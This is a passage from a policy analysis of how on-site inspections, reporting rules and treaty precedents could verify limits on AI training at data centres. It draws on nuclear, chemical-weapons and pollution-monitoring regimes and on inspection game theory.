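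The main check is the supplier's own diligence. Commerce expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre vets its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, an operator has to apply before the change, and no regular visit would reveal a failure to apply.

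Another part of the rule does require regular reports. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that these recipients must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster says that the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, must do the reporting. A monthly report would be the most frequent in any of these regimes, but its purpose is to show that chips have not been diverted.

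The Data Center Validated End-User programme, created in 2024, was closer to an inspection agreement. Commerce could approve a foreign data centre in advance, and the operator then received chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept conditions that included on-site reviews. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule also abolished this authorisation. Some individual deals still have conditions. An advisory published by Mondaq says the 2025 agreements on chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users.

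Congress may soon add a duty to verify where exported chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the three methods in the draft Chip Security Act are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mandates "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips, but they never put this in writing.

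Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March committee version of the bill that lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several options from which Commerce chooses. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so an operator could move incriminating items beforehand. This is a good objection where smuggled chips are concerned, but an operator hiding a training run would have nothing to move.

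*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that in December 2026 congressional leaders approved adding the bill to the annual defence package, which both chambers still had to pass. The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power. Location checks would give an inspectorate a more reliable count of the chips at each site, but the location signal is the same whether a chip is training a model or running one for customers.

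### Annual energy reports, and the rules compared

The EU also makes data centres report their energy use every year if their computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, which is about 370 chips at Colossus 1's ratio of 300 megawatts to 220,000 chips. The duty therefore covers many sites far smaller than those in the American proposal. However, each report covers a calendar year and is due the following May, so the energy for a run in January would be reported more than 16 months later, as part of an annual total. That total would rise if the site trained on chips that used to idle at night, but it would also rise if the site gained customers.

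The table shows whether each rule would reveal that a facility had moved from inference to training, and how late.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Interval | Would it reveal the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | Never took effect | Run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly, including plans for six months | Only for a run above the threshold; up to three months late if unplanned |
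| EU AI Act notice | In force | Model reaching 10^25 FLOP | Once, within two weeks | Only for a large model, and without identifying the site |
| EU information requests | In use since August 2026 | The Commission decides to ask | None fixed | Only if the Commission asked about it; weeks or months late |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer has a model above 10^26 operations | Normally every three months | Perhaps indirectly, up to three months late |
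| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Serious safety incident | Within 72 hours of the incident | No, unless the training led to an incident |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual audit | Yearly | Only if auditors examined computing records; up to a year late |
| US remote-access rule | In force | Serving restricted companies above 12 million units | Licence before the change | Only if the customer changed too, or an exemption ended |
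| US reports for five countries | In force | Chips sent under the exemption for US companies | Monthly | Probably not |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Export of an advanced chip | Commerce would decide | No |
| EU energy reports | In force | Power demand of 500 kilowatts | Yearly | No; the total appears up to 16 months later |
| Chinese algorithm registration | In force | Certain AI services offered to the public | When the service starts | No |

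More frequent reports would shorten some of these delays, but staff have time to write only a limited number. Commerce estimated that its quarterly survey would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which is about 80 hours per report for 15 companies. No company could do that much work every day for every site, so daily reporting would have to come from automatic records, with staff explaining only the unusual entries.

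### False declarations

One objection to all these schemes is that operators write their own reports. A company willing to train a forbidden model would probably file a false report too, so the requirement would create paperwork for honest companies without stopping that one.

Declarations are still useful, because an outsider can compare them with records that the operator does not control. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s but has 15,000. The manufacturer's sales records would show 5,000 more chips than the operator declared. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, those extra chips would also draw nearly 7 megawatts, which the electricity supplier would have billed to someone. To hide them, the operator would need false buyers for the chips and a hidden source of power. Malaysia may soon have the data for such a comparison. Its trade minister said in November, according to The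 Vanguard USA, that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use.

These comparisons are much better at exposing hidden chips than hidden uses. If an operator declares all 10,000 of its H100s but falsely states that they all run inference, it can use 1,000 of them for training and reach 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days. The sales records would still match the declaration, and the power bill would look like that of a busy inference site.

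Customer records could help here. An operator that claims to serve the public with 10,000 chips should have matching traffic and income, and the November export rule already requires suppliers to take an interest in who those customers are. But AI companies also run a lot of inference for themselves, for instance to test models or write the practice answers for reinforcement learning. They bill nobody for that work, so an operator could describe secret training as internal inference. To distinguish the two, an auditor would need records of what the chips computed and a way to tell whether the operator had altered them.

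Employees are another source of information that the operator cannot fully control, since a large training run needs engineers who know what they are working on. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A written declaration makes it easier for employees to come forward, because they can show that a specific statement is false. It is hard to predict how many would do so, especially in a country whose government had ordered the training.

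The main difficulty in using domestic reports for an international agreement is that they go to the government of the country where the operator is based or sells its models, which other states may suspect under a treaty. A foreign inspectorate would need both the declarations and the sales and power records to check them against. Manufacturers' records could help with chips that cross a border, but a state that makes its own chips would control both the declaration and the sales data. Confidentiality rules may also prevent sharing. The law behind the 2024 American proposal forbids disclosure of what companies report unless the president finds that withholding the information would harm national defence, so even a willing government might have to change its laws before sharing the reports.

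## Visits on fixed dates, annual quotas and random dates

Even if a foreign inspectorate receives an operator's declarations, someone still has to visit the site to check them. Governments have usually negotiated a number of visits per year. That leaves the dates open, and when an operator can stop an activity within minutes, the dates and how much warning the operator gets matter at least as much as the number of visits.

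### How treaties set the number

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could make 20 visits a year to the other's missile bases and support sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five (treaty text, Reagan Library, 1987). These quotas allowed each side 185 visits in total before inspections ended on 31 May 2001 (treaty summary, International Information Programs).

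The quota fell because the inspectors had less to do. Both sides had to destroy all of these missiles within three years, and afterwards the inspectors mostly had to confirm that empty bases had stayed empty. Inspecting data centres, by contrast, would probably take more work over time, as chips and algorithms improve.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 visits a year. Up to ten could be to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, or where the host had converted or destroyed weapons. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, there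 had been no visits for nearly six of its fifteen years.

Wasil and colleagues see New START's small number of highly structured visits as a suggestive precedent for data centres. It is a good precedent for counting chips. A warhead count is useful because the host can't easily add or remove warheads while the inspectors are on their way. Racks of chips are also hard to add or remove in that time, but the host can easily change the jobs running on them.

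The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the AI case because it covers ordinary factories that could make something forbidden. It sorts them by the chemicals they handle, and each class has its own limits for routine visits:

| Class of plant | Most visits per site per year | Shortest notice before arrival at the site | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 (toxic chemicals and ingredients for weapons, with limited commercial use) | 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
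| Schedule 3 (toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry makes in bulk) | 2 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | 2 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The convention sets no yearly maximum on visits to facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. The inspectorate decides how often to visit each facility based on the risk it poses. For lower-risk sites, a second cap limits each country's Schedule 3 and other plants to a combined total of three visits a year plus 5% of the number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these sites would receive at most eight visits a year.

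Five days' notice may be tolerable for a chemical plant, because cleaning pipes and reactors is slow and traces can remain. In the same five days, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete four training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

The IAEA limits its inspectors' time rather than the number of visits. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the model for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, uses a formula to set the yearly maximum for routine inspection. The unit is the person-day, which is one inspector having access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year. In the formula, E is the facility's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a kilogram of uranium counts for less the lower its enrichment.

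- A reactor or a sealed store gets at most one-sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days.
- A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, gets at most 30 × √E person-days, but this maximum is never below 450.
- Any other facility gets at most 100 + 0.4 × E person-days.

Under the square-root rule, a plant with 900 effective kilograms can receive 900 person-days of inspection, and one with four times as much material can receive only twice as many. Under a similar rule for data centres, inspections would increase too slowly as sites grew. A site with four times as many chips finishes the same run in a quarter of the time, so inspectors would need to visit four times as often to have the same chance of arriving during it.

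A quota can also be a political judgement. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of tremors. Each government chose its figure by deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, not by technical calculation, and every visit was also an opportunity for espionage. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

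Negotiators on AI would face the same trade-off. An inspector who checks whether a site is training may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work, so a host government has reason to keep the number of visits low even if it intends to comply.

### Notice, and what an operator can do with it

A state can agree to a quota of visits without agreeing to fixed dates. Under the INF Treaty, the inspecting side announced a visit at least 16 hours before its team landed, but named the site only 4 to 24 hours after landing. Within an hour of the site being named, the host had to restrict movement there until the inspectors arrived. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours at the site, and eight more if the host agreed.

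The procedure suited large missiles on large vehicles, which a regiment could not move out of a base unnoticed in an hour. It would be much less effective against software. A state secretly training at ten data centres could stop all ten when the announcement came and restart nine once the team had named the tenth. The nine would lose 20 to 40 hours each time. With 20 visits a year, that is 17 to 33 days, so the state would keep more than 90% of its training time at those sites.

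The IAEA gives less notice before inspecting more sensitive sites. INFCIRC/153 requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week for most other facilities. The agency may also carry out part of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

Two of its methods are useful models. At some plants that make reactor fuel, inspectors come on random days at short notice, and the operator reports its material movements every day to an electronic "mailbox" and cannot edit the reports afterwards. The operator has to file each report before knowing whether a visit will follow, so it risks being caught whenever it makes a false entry. At centrifuge enrichment plants, the operator has to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within about two hours of a request. That is too little time to undo the new piping normally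 needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

In general, inspectors must see the site before the operator, once warned, can make it look compliant again. Two hours is short enough for pipes. At a data centre, the operator only needs to save a checkpoint, stop the training job and start serving customers again, which may take no more than a few minutes. Even an unannounced inspector could spend longer than that at the gate, and the safety briefing alone could take up to an hour under the INF rules.

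Shorter notice therefore can't solve the problem for a purely visual inspection. An agreement could instead require operators to preserve the state of the machines the moment a visit begins, or to file running entries in something like the IAEA's mailbox, so that inspectors have an earlier record to compare with what they see. Both measures work only if the operator cannot secretly change the record. The hour of the visit also matters, because inspectors who always come during office hours would never see training at a site that runs it only at night, even if they chose the day at random.

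### The odds that a visit falls within a run

The arithmetic is simplest if the operator gets no usable warning and every moment is equally likely to bring a visit, whatever happened the day before. The average number of visits per year is λ and the length of the forbidden run is τ, measured in years. Divide the run into many short slices. If there are N of them, each has a chance of λτ/N of containing a visit, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − λτ/N)^N. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit during the run is therefore:

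P = 1 − e^(−λτ)

A site with 100,000 H100s would need 11.7 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, by the earlier calculation. With 12 random visits a year, λτ is 12 × 11.7 ÷ 365, or 0.38, and P is 32%. With 52 visits, P is 81%. The table gives the same calculation for other runs.

| Length of run | 4 visits a year | 12 a year | 52 a year | 365 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11% |
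| 1.2 days | 1.3% | 3.9% | 16% | 70% |
| 11.7 days | 12% | 32% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 117 days | 72% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If monthly visits follow a published calendar, the operator could start an 11.7-day run the day after one visit and finish well before the next, so inspectors would have no chance of arriving during the run. Making the same number of visits on random dates raises that chance to 32%. Random dates help very little with short runs. To have a 90% chance of arriving during a 2.8-hour run, inspectors would have to visit about 20 times a day, which is effectively a permanent presence.

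Dividing the run into sessions does not change these odds, which depend only on the total time spent training. In the earlier example, about 1,800 chips train for eight hours on 20 nights, a total of 160 hours. With 12 visits a year, at any hour of the day or night, the chance that at least one visit interrupts a session is about 20%.

Whether a 32% chance of detection is enough depends on what the operator could lose. If it cares only about the expected result, it will comply when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the chance of escape times the gain. At 32%, the penalty has to be a little more than twice the gain, and at 11% about eight times. A fine or a site closure might be large enough to deter a company, but a government that expected a lasting military advantage from the model might not consider any penalty large enough.

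All these percentages assume that an inspector who arrives during training recognises it, which is unlikely without activity logs or special tools. If inspectors recognise training only half the time, the effect is the same as halving the number of visits, and the 32% falls to about 17%. If the operator can hide the training before anyone reaches the racks, the figure falls to zero.

Random dates are a disadvantage where secure records let inspectors find a run after it has ended, because they leave some long gaps between visits. With 12 random visits a year, there is a 5% chance that more than 90 days will pass before the next one, whereas monthly visits on fixed dates are never more than about a month apart. A sensible schedule might therefore use fixed dates for reading secure logs and counting chips, and random visits to look for anything the logs might not record. The IAEA similarly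 combines a planned yearly stocktaking with random inspections in between.

A national quota spread over many sites gives much worse odds than those in the table. If 30 data centres share New START's 18 visits at random, each gets 0.6 a year on average, and the chance of a visit during an 11.7-day run at a given site is under 2%. Under the chemical convention's cap of eight visits for 100 sites, the chance would be about one in 400. Caps this low were tolerable for chemical plants partly because a plant leaves other evidence, but such infrequent visits would be almost useless for catching training in progress.

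For the same total inspection time, many brief visits are better than a few longer ones for catching a change of use, provided that two people can carry out the necessary tests in a day. The IAEA's 50 person-days for a reactor would allow 25 one-day visits by two people, with a 55% chance that at least one falls during the 11.7-day run. Five two-day visits by teams of five would have a chance of about 15%.

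### When the operator can count the visits

The formula assumes that past visits don't affect the chance of future ones, but under an annual quota they do. An operator that has seen all of the year's visits knows there will be no more until January, so an inspector with a quota has to consider what each visit reveals. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modelled this as a mathematical game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of his examples was an inspector who may investigate only a fixed number of seismic events under a test ban, the problem over which the negotiations stalled a year later. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), traces how a branch of game theory grew from such problems.

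In the basic version, n periods remain and the inspector has m visits left. In each period, the inspector decides whether to visit and the operator simultaneously decides whether to violate. The operator sees every visit and will violate at most once. An inspector who visits during a violation always detects it, and the game ends. The inspector's score is 0 if the operator complies throughout, −1 for an undetected violation and +b for a detected one, where b measures the penalty. The operator's score is the negative of the inspector's.

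Write v(n, m) for the score that the inspector can expect when both sides play as well as possible. A single period then looks like this:

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| Inspector stays away | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The left-hand column contains the same game with one period fewer, so v can be calculated recursively, starting from the shortest games. The recursion stops in two cases. If there are at least as many visits as periods, the inspector can visit in every period, so the operator complies and v = 0. If no visits remain, the operator violates without being caught, and v = −1.

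In between, a predictable choice loses for either side, so both have to randomise. The inspector visits with the probability p that makes complying and violating equally attractive to the operator:

p × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, m) = p × b − (1 − p)

Suppose there are two months, one visit and a penalty of b = 1. If the inspector uses the visit in the first month, none is left for the second, and v(1, 0) = −1. If the inspector saves it, the operator has to comply in the second month, and v(1, 1) = 0. The equation becomes −p = p − (1 − p), so p = 1/3. The inspector should visit in the first month one time in three and otherwise wait until the second. The expected score is −1/3 whether the operator violates in the first month or waits.

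A coin toss between the two months would be worse. The operator could comply in the first month and watch for the inspector. Half of the time the visit would come that month, leaving the operator free to commit a violation in the second. An unused visit continues to deter violations, so it helps to hold some in reserve. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a formula for longer games, where the same principle applies less strongly. With three visits in 12 months and the same penalty, the inspector should come in the first month with a probability of 22%, slightly less than the 25% of an even spread.

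The model also gives a rough estimate of how much the 1963 dispute mattered. Suppose seismographs had recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year, an invented number. The inspector's expected score would have been −0.72 with the three inspections the Soviets offered and −0.37 with the seven the Americans demanded. The four extra visits would have roughly halved the expected loss, but most of the tremors would still have gone uninspected.

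Von Stengel extends the game to an operator who may violate several times, with a different reward each time, and finds that the inspector's best probabilities of visiting do not change. They depend only on the number of periods and visits left and the size of the penalty. This is useful for AI data centres because inspectors may never learn of a training run they missed, and they can follow the schedule without knowing about it.

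He also shows that the inspectorate does better by publicly committing to the odds of an early visit. In the two-month game, if both sides keep their plans secret, the operator violates undetected 44% of the time, is caught 11% of the time and complies the rest of the time. If the inspectorate publicly commits to a one-in-three chance of an early visit, the operator has no reason to violate while a visit is outstanding. It violates only after an early visit, which happens 33% of the time. An inspectorate should therefore announce how it draws its dates but keep the dates secret, and it would help if the operator could verify afterwards that the draw was honest.

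The right timing also depends on what happens to an operator that gets caught. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a company with 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days in which to dump them in a river. Legal disposal costs half as much per load as getting caught, a company that gets caught can resume dumping the next day, and the inspector has one visit. The inspector's best plan is to use it on the first day with a probability of 50%. In Dresher's game, where discovery ends the game, an inspector with one visit in 20 days and b = 1 should come on the first day with a probability of 1 in 21. An AI treaty that only fined a site for each violation would therefore need a different schedule from one that closed the site or put it under permanent watch.

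The visits in a quota eventually run out, and no game of this kind removes that weakness. One remedy is to fix the daily probability of a visit instead of the yearly total. If inspectors have a 12 in 365 chance of visiting on any given day, they will average 12 visits a year, and the day after a visit will be as risky for the operator as any other. Host governments will probably still insist on a yearly maximum. A random schedule would include more than 18 visits in about 4% of years, so with a maximum of 18 the operator could seldom count on a safe period at the end of the year. A maximum of 12 would be too low for the random schedule in more than 40% of years.

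These models assume that each visit catches any violation in progress, so they overstate how well real inspections work. They also assume that each violation fits within one period. A training run that lasts several periods gives the inspector more than one chance to catch it, while a run of a few hours can go undetected even in a month when the inspector visits.

### What polluters did on days without monitoring

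No field data exist on data-centre inspections, but American air-pollution monitoring shows what can happen when people know the dates in advance. Many of the monitors that check whether an area meets federal limits on fine particles take only one 24-hour sample every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes beforehand. A local government has reason to care about the results, because an area that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules on industry.

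*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021, *American Economic Review*) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particle haze over the monitored areas, both on the one day in six when the monitors ran and on the five days when they did not. Because six days do not fit evenly into a week, the sampling days fall on each day of the week in turn, and ordinary differences between workdays and weekends cancel out. Weather has no six-day cycle either. A regular difference between sampled and unsampled days is therefore hard to explain except as a response to the schedule.

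Zou found that haze was about 1.6% thicker on days without monitoring. The gap came from cleaner air on monitored days, and it was larger when pollution was high and the area was in danger of breaking the limits. On monitored days, cities also issued more air-quality warnings, in which they typically ask residents and companies to pollute less. Some of the response may therefore have come from local officials who knew the schedule, not only from factories timing their emissions.

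The average of 1.6% is small, but most air pollution comes from traffic, heating and industry that nobody can easily reschedule, and much of it is legal on any day. The satellites also measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, rather than the ground-level particles that the law limits, and they cannot attribute the change to particular sources. A prohibited training run is under the control of one operator, who can pause it with almost no loss. If people with weak incentives and little control over total pollution adjusted to a published calendar, an operator with much more at stake would probably adjust far more.

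The monitors could not have revealed the gap, because they recorded nothing on the days when the air was worse. Zou needed a second measurement that ran every day and that polluters could not switch off. An inspectorate with continuous readings of a data centre's power use or network traffic could similarly check whether the site behaved differently around visits. A careful operator would try to keep the readings constant, so finding no difference would be weak evidence of compliance, but a regular change just before inspectors arrived would be a good reason to investigate further.

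## Procedures agreed for each facility

Even a well-timed inspection achieves little if the operator can keep inspectors away from the room or log that would show a violation. For chemical plants and nuclear facilities, the inspectorate and the host government agree beforehand on a document for each site that lists what inspectors may see, measure and record. This document is called a facility agreement under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a facility attachment at the IAEA. A similar document could fit inspections to a data centre's layout and business. However, the host has to agree to it, and a host with something to hide can stall or bargain for weak terms.

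### From design information to a signed document

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement with states, the host government first describes a facility's purpose, capacity and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator measures that material. IAEA staff check this design information against the building. They then divide the plant into material balance areas, zones for which the operator must account for all nuclear material that enters or leaves. They also choose strategic points, where measurements, cameras or seals provide the most information. The facility attachment lists these areas and points, along with the records the operator must keep and the reports it must send.

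In a data centre, a balance area might be a group of racks with a known number of cables in and out. During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the strategic points and look at the records, so a poor choice of points limits what they can find for years. If the parties left the storage system off the list of strategic points, inspectors on a routine visit would have no right to look there for checkpoints.

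According to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors promptly visit a newly declared facility to check the declaration, plan later inspections and work on the facility agreement. The two sides have 180 days to complete the agreement. They start from a model that the member states have approved, which sets the general form and content, so they only have to settle the details specific to the site.

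The model agreements took much longer than 180 days to adopt. The convention came into force in April 1997, so the first facility agreements were due late that year. Member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, adopted its *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) about a year after that deadline. The *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (1999) followed in June 1999, and the *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) in May 2000. Inspectors began their visits in June 1997, before any of these models was adopted.

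The IAEA has a similar safeguard against delay. It aims to finish the attachments within 90 days of a state's agreement taking effect, but it may apply the agreement's general procedures from the first day. A data-centre treaty would need such a rule even more, because an operator would gain a lot from slow talks if inspections could not begin until the talks ended. In 180 days, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete about 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

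### What the host can negotiate

Under the OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities, which handle the most dangerous chemicals, the host government fills in practical details such as working hours and holidays. The OPCW sets the frequency of visits itself, without negotiation, and can update it later. The length of a visit is more negotiable. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015), which contains the American rules for implementing the convention, leaves the length of a Schedule 1 inspection to the facility agreement but sets a standard length for Schedule 2 inspections.

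| | Chemical facility agreement | IAEA facility attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Set by the OPCW from its risk assessment | Planned inspection effort, below the maximum in the state's safeguards agreement |
| Access on routine visits | The declared plant, and more limited access to the rest of the site | Strategic points and records |
| Records | An agreed list | Agreed records and regular reports |
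| Measurements | Agreed sampling points, procedures and equipment | Agreed measurement points, cameras and seals |
| Left to inspectors | The inspection plan, and which samples and listed records to request | Which items to measure, and the timing of unannounced visits |

The parties to a Schedule 1 agreement can change some parts of it faster than others. Amending the main text requires new signatures and the approval of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. Most of the attachments can be changed by agreement between a representative of each side, and the change takes effect after four weeks unless one of them withdraws consent. Each side can update certain entries of its own without asking the other, including the OPCW's entry for frequency. A data-centre agreement could use the same arrangement, making the list of racks quicker to change than inspectors' basic rights.

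The convention's annex also covers strange readings from monitoring instruments that the OPCW has installed. OPCW staff must immediately find out whether the instrument failed or something happened at the plant, and inform the host. If the problem remains unresolved, they must establish the facts at once, with an inspection if necessary.

Treaties without an international inspectorate need another forum for disputes. Under New START, American and Russian officials met in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It could change inspection procedures without a new ratification, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights. But it could act only when both sides agreed, and either could stay away. The commission was due to meet in Cairo in November 2022 to discuss resuming inspections. Russia postponed the meeting, and it never took place.

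The IAEA's agreements provide for arbitration, which is slow. They also let its Board of Governors, a group of member states, call on a state to act without delay if the board decides that the action is essential and urgent for verification. The board can do this even while a dispute is pending. It cannot force the state to comply, but it can report a refusal to the Security Council.

### Shielding secrets

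Managed access lets inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The US government's *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement*, a draft for American plants, gives inspectors unimpeded access to the declared plant and managed access to other parts of the site. Under the convention's rules for managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit a chemical test to showing whether a listed substance is present, or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose at random.

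Under the American draft, inspectors may take some documents away, read others only on site, and read the most sensitive only while the host's representatives watch. Papers that inspectors may need again can go into a container that both sides seal and leave at the plant. If inspectors ask, each chemical sample is divided into at least four parts, so that the inspectors, the host government and the plant can each keep one after the test on site. A host that refuses a sample must explain why in writing, with supporting documents, and make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. The inspectors then record the refusal in their findings.

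The Bureau of Industry and Security writes American export rules for advanced chips. It also hosts and escorts OPCW inspectors at the plants its chemical rules cover.

Some of these methods would suit data centres. Both sides could hold a copy of the same log, as they each keep part of a chemical sample, so that neither could alter it unnoticed. An encrypted store that opens only with both sides' keys could serve as the sealed container. But the operator could hardly be allowed to log off the computers, because they are what the inspectors have come to examine. A test with a yes-or-no result is a better precedent. An instrument might show inspectors whether a job had changed a model's weights without revealing the weights or any customer's questions.

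There is not yet an instrument that rival states would trust to check what a data centre is computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would combine purpose-built verification hardware at each site with a shared data centre that both sides have examined and could use to run checks on confidential data. Until something like this works, a facility agreement could entitle inspectors to information that nobody can safely provide.

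### The IAEA's plans for each state

An inspectorate that can adapt its procedures to each facility also has to decide whether to treat identical facilities in different countries the same way. From 1991, the IAEA used uniform Safeguards Criteria, which specified what inspectors had to do at each type of facility, and how often. This was easy to defend as fair, but it meant that inspectors spent much of their effort in countries with many civilian reactors, such as Japan and Canada, whether or not anyone suspected those countries. Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, had also shown that a state could pass inspections of its declared material while working on a bomb elsewhere, partly in other buildings at a site that inspectors visited.

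Under the state-level concept, which the IAEA developed in the 2000s, analysts consider the country as a whole. They identify each technically plausible path to weapons material, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They then estimate how quickly the state could complete each path and choose inspections and other measures to detect the steps along it. Two countries with the same type of reactor may therefore receive different numbers of visits, for instance because only one can separate plutonium from used fuel.

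The case for this approach is that inspectors are scarce, and a visit is more useful where a violation would be quick or easy. The same argument applies to chips. A site with 100,000 H100s in a country with experienced model developers probably deserves more attention than an identical site in a country that would have to import the staff and software.

Russia led the opposition from 2012, and Iran and several other states shared some of its concerns. Russia argued that the IAEA's staff had developed the concept without proper approval from member states. It also argued that judgements about a whole country would be subjective and open to political pressure, whereas uniform criteria at least treated every state alike. It was particularly worried that intelligence supplied by one government could lead to heavier inspections of another country.

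The IAEA replied that the concept gave it no new powers. Its model agreement had long allowed it to take into account a state's nuclear fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting when deciding how much to inspect. In 2013 and 2014, it gave member states two detailed explanations. These limited the factors that could distinguish one state from another to a list of six:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state
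- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards in the state

The IAEA also promised to consult each state on its plan and to stay within the state's existing agreement. In September 2014, its General Conference welcomed these assurances. Russia continued to criticise the concept, and its objection still has some merit. The list does not include a government's foreign policy, but officials must use judgement to assess "cooperation", so a state with poor relations with the IAEA could suspect them of punishing it.

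This dispute would be harder to contain in an AI treaty. The IAEA had carried out inspections for decades before it began to treat states differently. A new inspectorate for data centres would have no such record, and its most important decisions would concern the United States and China, either of which could leave the treaty.

### An experiment with factory inspections

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the closest test of whether inspectors do better with a fixed rule or their own judgement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it expected trouble.

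The sample contained 960 plants, nearly half of them in textiles, according to Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement* (2018). Half received the extra inspections from August 2009, and the rest stayed under the regulator's normal practice. In the year before, plants in both groups averaged about 1.2 inspections, and roughly 40% received fewer than the regulator's rules required. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from plants assigned to the extra inspections.

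In describing their data, Duflo and colleagues note that inspectors cited the plants given extra inspections for more violations but did not penalise them more. Compliance rose only slightly. In one of the supplement's analyses, the extra inspections raised the share of pollution readings within the limits by about 2.5 percentage points, from about 60% in the comparison group, an increase barely larger than its standard error. Average pollution hardly changed.

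Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, they estimate, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have made its choices more effective.

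Weak enforcement may have contributed too. According to the supplement, the regulator took no further action about 70% of the time even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that plants in the United States cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after a Clean Air Act inspection. Their study was not an experiment, so something other than the inspection may explain part of the drop.

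The Gujarat result supports giving an AI inspectorate some freedom to choose its targets, because a treaty is also mainly concerned with a few extreme violators. But the threefold advantage comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison between two groups of plants. Past readings are also a better guide to where to inspect for pollution than for training, because a factory without a filter will probably still be dirty next month, while a data centre with a clean record can start a forbidden run in minutes.

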